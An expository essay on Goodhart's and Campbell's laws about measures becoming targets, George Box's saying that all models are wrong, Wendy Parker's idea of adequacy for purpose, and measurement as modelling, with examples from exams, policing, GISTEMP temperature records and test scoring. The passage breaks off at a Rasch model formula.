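# Goodhart's law, proxy categories and the saying that all models are wrong

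## Proxies, targets and the origin of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark in 1975, half in jest, about control of the money supply. Other writers have since reworded it and applied it to school tests, hospital waiting lists, police statistics and scientists' citation counts.

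A school-leaving examination illustrates the terms goal, measure, proxy and discrepancy. Teachers, parents and employers care about learning, meaning what a pupil knows and can do, next year as well as today. Learning is the goal, G. Nobody can observe it directly, but an examiner can set forty questions and mark the answers by a fixed scheme. The resulting mark is a measure, M, as long as someone reads it as information about learning. When a university admits applicants on their marks because it cannot observe their learning, the mark is a proxy. Mark and learning seldom agree exactly, since one pupil slept badly and another had revised just the chapter that came up. The difference is the discrepancy, ξ (the Greek letter xi), so M = G + ξ. This equation only defines ξ. It assumes that mark and learning share a scale, and it does not specify how large ξ is or where it comes from.

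Schools often sort the marks into categories, such as pass and fail. Each category has a rule of membership, such as 50 marks or more, and people infer further things about its members, for instance that someone who passed mathematics will cope with an engineering course. A category can serve as a proxy just as a number can. Either becomes a target when somebody rewards people for reaching it, or when people set out to reach it. A ministry that pays schools for a higher pass rate, because passes usually go with learning, has made the pass a target. The pass becomes a normative target when people treat it as what ought to be the case, and no longer only as a sign of it. This happens if the ministry comes to believe that every pupil ought to pass, and regards a pupil without the certificate as uneducated whatever that pupil knows.

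Researchers interviewed by the University of Bonn (2023) say that students or teachers may find ways to raise scores without raising knowledge, so that the score no longer measures what it was designed to measure. Hospitals can do the same with waiting lists. The blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025) describes a surgical department that must operate within six months and, at the deadline, sends the patient back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the waiting period. The Goodhart effect occurs when aiming at a proxy weakens its link to the goal. A test can also become a poor measure because the syllabus changes, or be one from the start, but neither is an example of the Goodhart effect.

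### Why anyone uses a proxy

People mostly use proxies because they can't measure the goal when they have to decide. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists possible goals of education: a student's future academic contribution, satisfaction with life, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity, and informed citizenship. All of these are hard to measure, some conflict with others, and several can be seen only decades after a university has to choose its students.

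People choose many other proxies for their low cost and convenience. Nutrition researchers ask people what they ate because asking is much easier than measuring what they actually consumed, although the answers are inaccurate and easy to falsify. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each, and recommended it partly because anyone could compute it from an existing database. In Manheim's view, the availability of data largely determined that choice.

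People also use proxies because they need to compare. A teacher who has known a pupil for five years can probably give a better account of that pupil's learning than any examination. But an admissions office with applicants from three hundred schools cannot compare three hundred teachers' accounts, and a rejected applicant would have no way to contest the result. A common exam with a common marking scheme is less accurate about each pupil, but it gives a number that means roughly the same thing everywhere. Manheim credits metrics with making evaluation possible and with real improvements in medicine, education and business, so people can seldom follow the advice to "measure the goal instead". But a proxy may differ greatly from the goal even before anyone aims at it. According to Manheim, grade averages and college completion correlate poorly with the long-term outcomes that people want from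 education.

### Goodhart's footnote and Campbell's two laws

In July 1975 Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He had noticed that whichever measure of money a central bank chose to steer by was almost always the one whose past relation to incomes broke down worst. In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the sentence a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The paper's argument did not depend on it. According to *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving*, the sentence began with the words "Ignoring Goodhart's law", so Goodhart named the law in order to set it aside. A bibliography of the Reserve Bank of Australia records that the proceedings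 came out in 1976 with two papers by Goodhart, and later writers differ on which one they cite as the source. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled the law as a "jocular footnote" and misremembered its wording, writing that the regularity "will collapse" instead of "will tend to collapse".

A statistical regularity is a pattern in past data: two quantities have moved together often enough for someone to predict one from the other. Some patterns are coincidences, which can be expected to vanish. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart had in mind patterns that are real but depend on the institutions of their time. In Steele's example, couples buy wedding rings some time before the ceremony, so ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples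 marry without them or have children without marrying, and the pattern disappears even though the data were sound. Steele also quotes a weaker claim of Goodhart's, which is easier to defend than the claim that such patterns collapse. Past relationships depended on the policy aims of the period, so there would be "no guarantee of their exact continuation" under a different policy.

The economist Robert Lucas gave the weaker point a theoretical basis at about the same time. According to the Lucas critique, a forecaster cannot apply relationships estimated under one policy to another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. A model that includes those adjustments may still forecast well, which is why Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the critique. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart takes his own remark to contain the core of the critique and also to cover the behaviour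 of officials. Officials who have announced a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell worked on methods for evaluating social programmes, and he worried about what happens to a statistic when budgets and careers depend on it. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator when they make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Heavier use also makes the indicator likelier to distort and corrupt the very activities that it is supposed to track. He called these two laws, and they are separable because the first concerns the indicator and the second concerns the activity it measures.

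Campbell found examples of both in American police departments. Some jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could make the rate inaccurate by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could also raise it by rewarding confessions. A burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence for admitting to a string of earlier unsolved burglaries, and the researcher Campbell cites believed that many of these confessions were false. A false confession would harm justice as well as make the rate inaccurate.

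Campbell's school example comes from Texarkana, where outside contractors taught undereducated children with teaching machines, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended themselves by arguing that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, in other words that M had been G all along. Most people found this scandalous. Campbell concluded that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching suffers.

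Campbell himself called his evidence for the law predominantly anecdotal. His closest thing to a comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and few protected the census. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made almost no use of the census figures. The contrast is suggestive, but elections and censuses differ in many other ways. Another of his examples suggests that heavy use does not corrupt every indicator. He names the official cost-of-living index as an established tool of social decision-making, and a few pages later says it seems relatively immune to distortion.

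Campbell has a better claim than Goodhart to having stated the idea first. He presented a version of the paper at Visegrád in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and Jeffery Rodamar, who argued for his priority in 2018, dates various formulations back to 1969. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant grant that Campbell's law arguably has precedence, and Manheim later wrote that Campbell seems to have found the idea first. The phenomenon was known before either man described it. Campbell cites a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures and studies of Soviet industry from the same decade, in which a nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was set by weight and the smallest if it was set by number.

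### From a regularity to any measure

Goodhart had written about regularities and Campbell about social indicators. Keith Hoskin extended the idea to measures of every kind in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, where he restated Goodhart's remark as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" (quoted by Manheim). Hoskin thought this effect inevitably accompanies accountability, a practice in which he believed "is" and "ought" merge. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took up Hoskin's point in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and gave it the wording that people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

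Strathern's sentence is better written than Goodhart's, but it makes a different claim. Anyone can check whether a regularity has collapsed by testing whether one series still predicts the other, but whether a measure is still "good" depends on what somebody wants it for. Strathern also dropped the hedges. Goodhart wrote "tend to", and Campbell's "the more" made corruption a matter of degree, so that light use would bring light corruption. In Strathern's sentence, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The slogan also omits the damage to the activity being measured, which was half of Campbell's point. Strathern's paper does include it, and the abstract describes audit as having a life of its own "that jeopardizes the life it audits".

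Strathern's own example is the 2.1, the second-highest class of British honours degree. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one graduate from another. This can happen without anyone cheating or learning less. Employers would lose information about how graduates differ whether every student worked up to the standard or examiners marked more leniently, but only the lenient marking would be a failure of education.

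Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have interpreted the law so widely that it is perhaps no longer clear what the term means. An invented example separates the main readings. Three pupils have learned 40, 60 and 80 per cent of a syllabus, and their marks are 40, 60 and 80. Their school then drills all of them in examination technique, which raises their marks to 50, 70 and 90 but teaches them nothing more of the syllabus. Because every mark has risen by the same amount, marks and learning are still perfectly correlated, and a university looking for the strongest pupil will still find the right one. But a minister who takes the average mark as the level of learning will overestimate it by ten points. If the school had instead drilled only the weakest pupil, raising that mark from 40 to 65, the ranking would also be wrong and the correlation weaker. In a third case, marks still match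 knowledge of the syllabus exactly, but the schooling gets worse because teachers drop music and laboratory work to make room for what the examination covers.

Goodhart's law can be a claim about a correlation, a measure in a particular use, or a whole practice, and evidence about one may not settle the others. For example, if examination marks still predicted success at university after twenty years of published school rankings, that would be good evidence against Goodhart's statement, but it would hardly answer Campbell's complaint about what happens in classrooms.

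Whichever reading we adopt, we still need to explain how aiming at a proxy spoils it, under what conditions this happens, and whether it must. A proxy differs somewhat from what it stands for even before anyone aims at it, and if the statistician George Box was right that all models are wrong but some are useful, no proxy is perfect. So we also need to explain what makes a measure good in the first place, and exactly what it loses when it becomes a target.

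## What "all models are wrong" means, and useful for what

George Box (1919–2013) was a British statistician who worked mainly on the design of experiments. He published the first half of his saying, "all models are wrong", in a 1976 paper called "Science and Statistics", and the full saying in 1979. He used "model" chiefly to mean a formula, with some allowance for chance, that describes how one quantity depends on others. His argument applies equally to any simplified representation that people use to predict, explain, measure or decide.

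### Box's argument

Box wrote that "in nature there never was a normal distribution, there never was a straight line". The normal distribution is the bell-shaped curve that statisticians fit to heights, measurement errors and exam marks. The curve extends without end in both directions, so fitting it to marks out of 100 gives small probabilities to impossible marks such as −5 and 112. No real set of marks follows the curve exactly, but calculations that assume it are often accurate enough to be useful.

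Box drew two pieces of advice from this. The first was that scientists should look for an economical description, because adding detail cannot make a model correct. He cited William of Occam, the medieval philosopher of simplicity, and thought overelaborate models were often a mark of mediocrity. The second was that scientists should look for what is "importantly wrong" with a model and not worry about minor faults while serious ones remain, since someone who tries to remove every fault will never finish.

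An invented example shows how one false assumption can be harmless and another serious. A researcher compares two ways of teaching, using 300 pupils in ten classes, five classes for each method, and finds a gap of four marks between them. The textbook calculation assumes that marks follow a normal curve and that each pupil's mark is independent of every other's. Both assumptions are false. With 150 pupils on each side, the exact shape of the curve makes almost no difference. But pupils in one class share a teacher, and if a fifth of the variation in marks lies between classes, the 300 pupils give only about as much information as 44 independent ones would. If marks have a standard deviation of 15, the textbook calculation gives a typical chance difference of 1.7 marks, but the real figure is about 4.5. So the four-mark gap, which looked convincing, is quite likely to be luck.

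Box's way to reason with a model while believing it false was to alternate between two roles, sponsor and critic. As sponsor, the analyst assumes for the time being that the model is true and does the best calculation on that assumption. As critic, the analyst assumes that the model may be seriously faulty and examines the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted values) for patterns that chance would not leave. Any pattern suggests a revised model, which the analyst then sponsors in turn. In the teaching example, the sponsor works out the four-mark gap and its margin of error. The critic plots the residuals class by class, notices that whole classes sit above or below their expected values, and adds a term for the class. The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar point in a 2011 post quoted in Language Log's *Gelman and Picasso*. Gelman argued that once people admit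 that model and world differ, they can make assumptions without fear of making mistakes and can also check how well the model fits.

Many people cite the 1976 paper for the full saying, but it isn't there. In *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), Rick Wicklin of the statistical software company SAS traces the wording and credits Matt Tenan with pointing out the earliest complete version, a section heading in a talk that Box gave in April 1978 and published in 1979. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch had already written in 1960 that models need to be applicable, not true. Box's example in the 1979 paper, which *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024) reprints in part, is the ideal gas law, by which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. No real gas obeys it exactly. For carbon dioxide in an ordinary room, the law is off by about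 half a per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. At the same temperature and a little over 60 atmospheres, just before the gas turns to liquid, it is about twice as dense as the law implies, so an engineer who used the law to design a storage cylinder would get the capacity badly wrong.

Most people quote the saying from *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces* (1987), a textbook Box wrote with Norman Draper. Box and Draper were fitting polynomials, such as a + bx + cx², to an unknown curve. They wrote that a polynomial can be useful even though it is only an approximation, because all models are approximations: "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful." Earlier in the book (p. 74, according to the quotation collection WIST), they posed a practical question about models: "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". This version is less well known but a better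 guide to practice, because it makes wrongness a matter of degree, and an investigator can try to find out how much a given use will tolerate.

### Incomplete, idealised or false

"Wrong" can mean several things, and the saying is not equally true in all of them.

A model may be wrong only in the sense that it leaves things out. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* (2013) reaches Box's conclusion by arguing that no model is like its target in every respect, so none is right by the highest standard. The British statistician David Cox objected in 1995 that it is unhelpful to call models wrong on such grounds, because the word "model" already implies simplification. J. Michael Steele, a statistician (not the Steele who wrote on Goodhart's law), compared models to city maps. A map that misnames a street is wrong, but nobody calls a map wrong for leaving out the trees. A reader commenting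 on *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*, a post on Gelman's blog, similarly argued that it would be bizarre to call the equations for how a solid bends wrong because they leave out its colour. Gelman, replying to Steele in 2008, accepted the general point about maps but defended the saying because it draws attention to imperfections that users of models tend to forget.

Cox and Steele are right about the word. A statement can leave things out without being wrong, as "Paris is in France" does. But an omission can lead to an error. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the prices of LEGO sets. The relation between a set's price and the minimum age printed on its box comes out positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the analyst accounts for other variables, such as the number and weight of the pieces. All these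 calculations may be free of mistakes, but someone who reads one of them as the effect of age on price may still have the direction wrong.

Other models are idealised, meaning that their makers include something they know to be untrue because it helps. They may treat gas molecules as points without size, or draw a curved relationship as a straight line. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* distinguishes these deliberate distortions, which make a model easier to teach or compute, from mere neglect of detail. For example, the straight lines and even spacing of the London Underground map help passengers work out where to change trains. They mislead a visitor deciding whether to walk, since some neighbouring stations are less than 300 metres apart. An idealisation does no harm as long as the conclusion would be much the same without it.

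Steele's comparison is less convincing here. Map readers share a convention about what a street map shows, and they seldom blame it for what it leaves out. Readers of a regression equation or an examination mark have no similar convention, and can easily draw a conclusion that the idealisation has made invalid. This is a good reason to examine idealisations. However, in *A Model Discipline* (2012) the political scientists Kevin Clarke and David Primo argued that checking assumptions is crucial for models fitted to data but unimportant for theoretical ones, whose assumptions are never perfectly realistic anyway. LSE's reviewer calls this a fallacy, because statistical assumptions are never exactly right either, yet everyone agrees they need scrutiny. The reviewer adds that a map of Narnia is of little use to someone who lives in London, and that theoretical models are supposed to be useful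 too.

Finally, a model may be false, meaning that it implies something untrue about its target. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi take this view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They write that all the models used in the field they discuss are "actually false", and that with enough data an analyst could reject any of them at any level of confidence. They still regard fitting models as the crux of data analysis.

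Suppose someone models births as tosses of a fair coin, so that half of all babies are expected to be boys. The real share is about 51.2 per cent. In a sample of 100 births, the typical chance error is five percentage points, so nobody would notice the difference. In a million births, the typical chance error is 0.05 points and the 1.2-point difference is 24 times as large, so the model is certainly false. A head teacher planning changing rooms for 400 pupils can still use it, because it predicts 200 boys instead of 205. But it is unsuitable for a demographer looking for signs of sex-selective abortion, because it predicts 12,000 too few boys per million births, an error that could hide or mimic those signs.

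Even in this sense, "all" goes too far. Another reader of Gelman's blog offered the model that it is cold in winter and hot in summer. This claims so little that it is correct for temperate climates, yet it is useful for deciding when to have a boiler serviced. The blog post itself advertises a 2009 talk by the statistician Thad Tarpey, who argued that a model is a means of extracting information from data, that it can be correct without being the whole truth, and that the idea of a "wrong" model can itself lead to wrong conclusions. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) proposes that "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful." It draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an interpreter can make sense of someone's beliefs only if most of them are true. The paper treats a model in serious use as a system of beliefs that analysts and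 data have already made largely true. This may well describe mature models, but Box could accept it, because a model can be right about most things and wrong about the one on which a decision depends. The argument also has little bearing on idealisations, because nobody who fits a normal curve to marks out of 100 believes that a pupil could score 112.

False models are not all equally good. In a passage reposted as *When all the models are wrong*, the statistician Larry Wasserman (2000) wrote that it sometimes makes sense to compare models even when we believe none of them. Newton's physics and general relativity, for example, are both wrong but still worth comparing.

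### Whether simple models are better

Box's preference for economy is a separate claim, and it is more open to dispute. The traditional argument for it is that a formula with a modest number of parameters (adjustable numbers) should predict new data best. Data contain a stable pattern and some accidental variation. A formula with few parameters may be unable to fit the pattern. One with many can fit the accidental variation as well, and then it predicts new data badly.

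Dubova and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, show where this reasoning fails. They reproduce a demonstration in which the data come from a cubic curve (a polynomial of degree three). A straight line fits the data poorly, a cubic fits well, and a polynomial of degree twenty predicts badly, as the traditional case implies. But a polynomial of degree one thousand predicts well again. When a model has far more parameters than there are data points, many curves pass through all the points, and common fitting procedures tend to produce one that generalises well. Statisticians call this double descent because the prediction error falls, rises, and falls again. According to the article, how well such models perform in entirely new settings is still an open question.

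The word "simple" is also ambiguous. Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony by components, which means having few causes, variables or mechanisms, from parsimony by constraints, which means being able to fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, is complex in the first sense because it has many theoretical components, but simple in the second because its predictions are extremely precise. A constraint helps only if it is roughly true. It is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, since that is true of most untested drugs. It would be a poor start to assume that aspirin has no side effects, because its effects on the body are well known.

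The evidence doesn't always favour complex models either. The same article cites research on criminal reoffending and on the life outcomes of children from fragile families, where complex models have shown little advantage over those that use a few important variables. Doctors have used simple decision trees to decide which accident victims to treat first. The article also describes a computer simulation that should worry anyone who relies on Box's loop, because simulated scientists who chose their experiments at random ended up with better models than those who let their current, faulty model guide the choice. A critic who looks only where the model suggests may never find its most serious error. The article concludes that scientists should use simple and complex models together, for instance by letting a complex model find structure in the data and then condensing it into a simpler one.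 Psychologists did this with about 40 million answers to moral dilemmas.

Gelman had already complained in 2004 that he had never seen a good general justification for parsimony. He often used simple models because they were easier to fit and understand, but he did not claim they were better. He quoted the computer scientist Radford Neal, who advised that when a simple model outperforms a complex one, the modeler should find out why and build a different complex model that captures the reason. In the discussion that followed, Gelman conceded that social scientists easily lose control of large models when they have little data.

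Box's claim that elaboration will not produce a correct model still holds. But his advice to prefer economical models holds only in some conditions, because elaboration can make a model more useful. Dubova and colleagues describe parsimony as a proxy that scientists use for accuracy, ease of understanding and low resource use. Like other proxies, it is sometimes a poor one, and which of these qualities matters most depends on what the model is for.

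### Adequacy for purpose

*Models and Simulations in Material Science* defines a good model roughly as one that is useful and not too wrong. It also points out that nobody can establish exactly how a model differs from its target, because investigators only ever compare models with data and with one another. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) question whether a theory should be judged by its overall closeness to the facts. They argue that a theory can get most of its empirical predictions wrong and still help people understand or manage the world. Similarly, a bread knife is a better buy for cutting bread than a Swiss Army knife, which costs more and cuts bread less well. The two allow that a theory with few errors anywhere would suit someone who never wanted to think about which theory to use for which prediction. Such a theory may still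 do a particular job less well than a specialized one.

In 2020, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker published an account that makes "useful" precise enough to test. She observes that it makes little sense to ask whether data confirm a model as a whole when its makers knew from the outset that parts of it were false. Investigators can instead test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose, and Parker defines adequacy in two ways.

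- A model is adequate for a purpose in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if, in uses of that type, the purpose is very likely to be achieved.

A model can be adequate in a single instance by luck. A climate scientist may use a model to decide whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and reach the correct answer, even though the model would often mislead in similar studies. To be adequate for a type of use, which consists of certain users, a method and a range of circumstances, a model must be reliable. Anyone deciding in advance whether to trust a model needs to know about this reliability.

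Parker's main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. The model's purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places will exceed set danger levels within 48 hours. Its users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow their own procedure. The circumstances are the usual ones, with no power cuts to the computers and a climate like today's. The model is adequate if forecasters using it this way are very likely to be right about whether the surge will exceed the danger levels.

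An invented example shows how this differs from accuracy. If the danger level is three metres, a forecast of five metres when six arrive is off by a full metre but still correctly predicts danger. A forecast of 2.9 metres when 3.1 arrive misses the danger, although it is off by only 20 centimetres. Whether errors of a given size matter therefore depends on how often surges come close to the danger level. The other conditions also matter. The same program might fail if forecasters had poorer wind data, if the sea level had risen, if an untrained official had to interpret the output, or if the purpose were to predict the depth of water in a particular street.

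The definition depends heavily on stating the purpose carefully. If the surge passes three metres in only two forecasts out of a hundred, a forecaster who always answers "no" will be right 98 times. Read literally, the definition would count this useless rule as adequate, though the purpose was clearly to warn people of nearly every dangerous surge without too many false alarms. Parker does say that evaluators must first work out what the purpose is and what would count as achieving it. "Very likely" also needs a number, which the model cannot supply because it depends on how bad a missed flood and a needless evacuation would be.

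Parker uses the term "fitness" for purposes that can be achieved to different degrees. If the aim is to improve Illinois high-school students' knowledge of world geography, any gain counts as success, and a larger gain is better. The fitter of two teaching models is the one that reliably produces the larger gain.

A model is adequate for a particular use, so its success in other uses is limited evidence that it will suit this one. Investigators do not want to wait for a nuclear accident to learn whether a model correctly predicts the spread of radioactive material, so they may test it on other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results give only weak support. A Dutch team that Parker discusses could not wait for the outcome either, because it had to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. The team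 checked parts of its model against past observations and asked experts whether the model's responses to changes in the dikes were plausible. It also needed a model that was clear enough to use in discussion with the people affected and fast enough to compare many policies, so a more faithful model that took months to run would have been worse for the job.

### Four objections to Parker's account

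One of the four objections Parker answers is that the standard is too demanding to be useful, because evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model meets it. The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks this is the case for long-term climate prediction, and recommends judging climate models by whether they reveal real possibilities, meaning outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve, and that if evaluators still can't tell whether a model is adequate for anything of interest, the problem is the state of knowledge rather than the standard. This seems right, but a town deciding how high to build a sea wall may need a prediction, and a list of possibilities will not give it the same guidance.

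Another objection is that scientists sometimes want to represent something accurately without any further use in mind. Parker sees no reason accurate representation cannot count as a purpose. This answers the objection but makes the account less distinctive, because anyone who prefers overall accuracy can now state that preference in Parker's terms.

Parker's verdict on a model covers only the use in question, so a model that is inadequate with one method or user may be adequate with another. This is also a reply to critics who may think it unfair to blame a highly faithful model for a careless method or a confused user. Scientists often have only an imperfect method, and they want to know whether the model will succeed with it. If it won't, they can still improve the method and keep the model.

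The last objection is that focusing on users and circumstances obscures the value of accuracy, which will be all that matters once computers are fast enough. Parker agrees that faithful models are desirable for many purposes. But human minds will still have limits when computers are faster, and an explanation is no use to people who can't follow it. Until then, a model that takes too long to run can make a project fail, just as an inaccurate one can.

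### What the saying alone can settle

People can use Box's saying to dismiss models or to excuse bad ones. In a 2008 article on the end of theory, the journalist Chris Anderson attributed the line "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them" to Peter Norvig, then Google's research director. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies having said this and calls it silly. Clarke and Primo came close to excusing bad models when they argued that nobody need ask how realistic a theoretical model's assumptions are, since they are never perfectly realistic.

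Both uses fail because, if every model is wrong, wrongness cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. A head teacher who wants to abolish an examination because its marks are imperfect would have to abolish whatever replaced it. An examination board that answers criticism by observing that no test is perfect could defend random marks in the same way. Each of them still has to specify a use: which decision the marks are for, who will read them, how examiners award them, and under what conditions pupils sit the paper. An examination may be very likely to pick out most of the fifty strongest applicants from three hundred, but quite unlikely to reveal whether a pupil with 62 marks knows more than one with 60. If a ministry begins to pay schools according to the marks, the circumstances of use have changed, so earlier evidence is only an indirect test of what the marks are good for now.

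## Measures as models

Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers have argued that nobody can measure anything without a model. People tend to think instead that measuring is reading off a fact, and that modelling is making assumptions where facts are missing. If these philosophers are right, Box's saying applies to measures too, and some of the discrepancy between a measure and its goal comes from the modelling.

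### From a reading to a value

Eran Tal, one of these philosophers, sets out the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* that getting from a reading to an outcome requires a model of the instrument, the object and the surroundings. A reading is the final state of an instrument, such as the height of a mercury column, the digits on a display or the ticks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the object, with a unit and a margin, for example that a stone weighs 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68 per cent.

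Even a mercury thermometer depends on a model. Its maker marks the height of the mercury in melting ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance into 100 equal parts, which assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. An alcohol thermometer marked in the same way agrees with it at both ends but differs by several degrees in between, and nobody can tell from the columns alone which one is wrong. Anyone using the thermometer to measure air temperature also assumes that the bulb is as warm as the air. If the sun is shining on the bulb, the reading can be correct for the bulb but wrong for the air. Some of these assumptions are idealisations, which seem to threaten the accuracy of the result, as Tal (2013) notes in *A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*.

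Bas van Fraassen's account is similar. On the physical level, an instrument interacts with an object and ends up in some state. On the abstract level, a theory defines the space of the object's possible states, and measuring places the object in one region of that space. Someone entering a room may know only that it is between 10 and 30 °C, and a thermometer might narrow this to between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The width of the remaining region is the uncertainty, which depends on the theory as well as the instrument.

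Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, regard a result without a stated uncertainty as incomplete. They estimate the uncertainty by listing everything that could have affected the result and how much each could contribute. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, give the example of measuring a piece of string with a metal tape. Faults in the tape's manufacture contribute 0.2 mm, its bending 0.3 mm and its expansion in the heat 0.1 mm. The string may not lie straight (3 mm), it may stretch or shrink (2 mm), and its ends are frayed (2 mm). Imperfect alignment of tape and string and the limits of reading the scale contribute 0.5 mm each. Squaring the eight figures, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum gives a total uncertainty of 4.2 mm. A perfect tape would hardly reduce this, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the string.

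The rule for combining the figures is itself a modelling assumption, because it treats the eight effects as independent, so that they partly cancel. If they all worked in the same direction, the total would be 8.6 mm. A string that does not lie straight can only come out too short.

How much of this matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. Under the metrologists' official guide, a measurement model is adequate if its user has corrected for all known effects and the uncertainty covers everything that could reasonably matter. Bokulich and Parker find this too strict for most scientific work, and also too lax, because it does not specify how accurate the corrections must be. They apply Parker's standard of adequacy for purpose instead. Suppose researchers with a rain gauge want to know whether more than nine inches fell in a month, and their largest source of error by far is the correction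 for rain lost to the wind. If even that error is too small to change the answer, they can ignore the other errors.

### A temperature that no thermometer shows

NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies takes the same reasoning much further in GISTEMP, its record of how the average temperature at the Earth's surface has changed since 1880. In *Improvements in the GISTEMP Uncertainty Model*, Lenssen, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) describe how they turn station readings into one number a year, and what can go wrong in the process.

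The makers work with anomalies, which are differences from the 1951–1980 average. A mountain station is colder than one in the valley, but both are likely to have warm years at the same time, so anomalies are much easier to average than temperatures. The WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, puts 2025's average temperature at 15.08 °C, with a margin of uncertainty of about 0.5 °C. But it puts the year at 1.44 °C above the 1850–1900 average with a margin of only 0.13 °C.

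Station records also contain jumps not caused by the climate, such as those that occur when staff move a thermometer into a new kind of shelter. A program compares each station with its neighbours and removes jumps that the neighbours do not share. This works only if the neighbours did not all change at once, and the program misses jumps smaller than about 0.2 °C. Cities also warm the stations inside them, but correcting for this changes the global figure by only about 0.01 °C.

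Large areas have no stations. The makers divide the Earth into 8,000 boxes of equal area and estimate each land box from every station within 1,200 km, weighting a station 300 km away three times as heavily as one 900 km away. The estimate will be wrong wherever an unobserved region behaves differently from its surroundings. Leaving the empty boxes out, as the makers of the British record HadCRUT4 did, amounts to assuming that they warmed as much as the rest. Many of them are in the Arctic, which has warmed faster.

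Over the open ocean, the makers use water temperature in place of air temperature. Ships' crews have changed the kind of bucket they use to collect the water, so these readings need their own corrections. Finally, the makers average the boxes and combine the uncertainties for land and sea as if they were independent. If land and sea errors tend to go in the same direction, the real uncertainty is larger.

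Lenssen and colleagues write the result as A(t) = μ(t) + ε(t), where the calculated anomaly A for year t is the true anomaly μ plus an error ε. This is the equation M = G + ξ applied to each year. The equation alone only defines the error, but they also assume that the errors average zero and estimate their spread. To find the error due to missing stations, they took a reanalysis, a complete reconstruction of recent weather from observations and a weather model, and treated it as the truth. They hid every place that had no station in a given period, such as the 1880s, repeated the calculation, and compared the results. With the other sources of error included, the 95 per cent margin is about 0.05 °C for the last fifty years and 0.15 °C for 1880. When they checked the assumption that the errors average zero, they found that the method exaggerated the land anomaly by about 1.1 per cent, even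 with an imaginary station in every land box.

These margins are small beside more than one degree of warming, so the record is good enough to show that the Earth has warmed, but ranking single years is harder. In January 2015 NASA gave 2014 a 38 per cent chance of being the warmest year so far. Lenssen and colleagues raised this to 79 per cent using a fuller model of the errors. GISTEMP and one other record rank 2025 second warmest, while six others rank it third. According to AP's *Scientists say another hot year is a warning shot* (2026), officials called 2023 and 2025 practically a tie because they were only 0.02 °C apart.

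An estimate of uncertainty is no better than the list of errors it is based on. Bokulich and Parker recall the OPERA experiment of 2011, in which physicists measured neutrinos arriving 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The known sources of error came to about 10 nanoseconds, so the result seemed very unlikely to be due to chance. The actual causes were a loose fibre-optic cable and a drifting clock, which the error estimate had not included.

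### What a test mark assumes

An exam mark of 25 out of 40 is a reading, and turning it into a claim about learning also requires a model, though examiners seldom write that model down.

Somebody has to choose the questions. Forty of them stand in for the thousands that a syllabus would allow, and if examiners prefer questions that are easy to mark, the total will leave out whatever cannot be asked in that form. Somebody also has to decide how to add them up. One mark per question makes a subtraction worth as much as a quadratic equation, which looks arbitrary. Georg Rasch devised a model that shows when a simple total is nevertheless the right thing to use:

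ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

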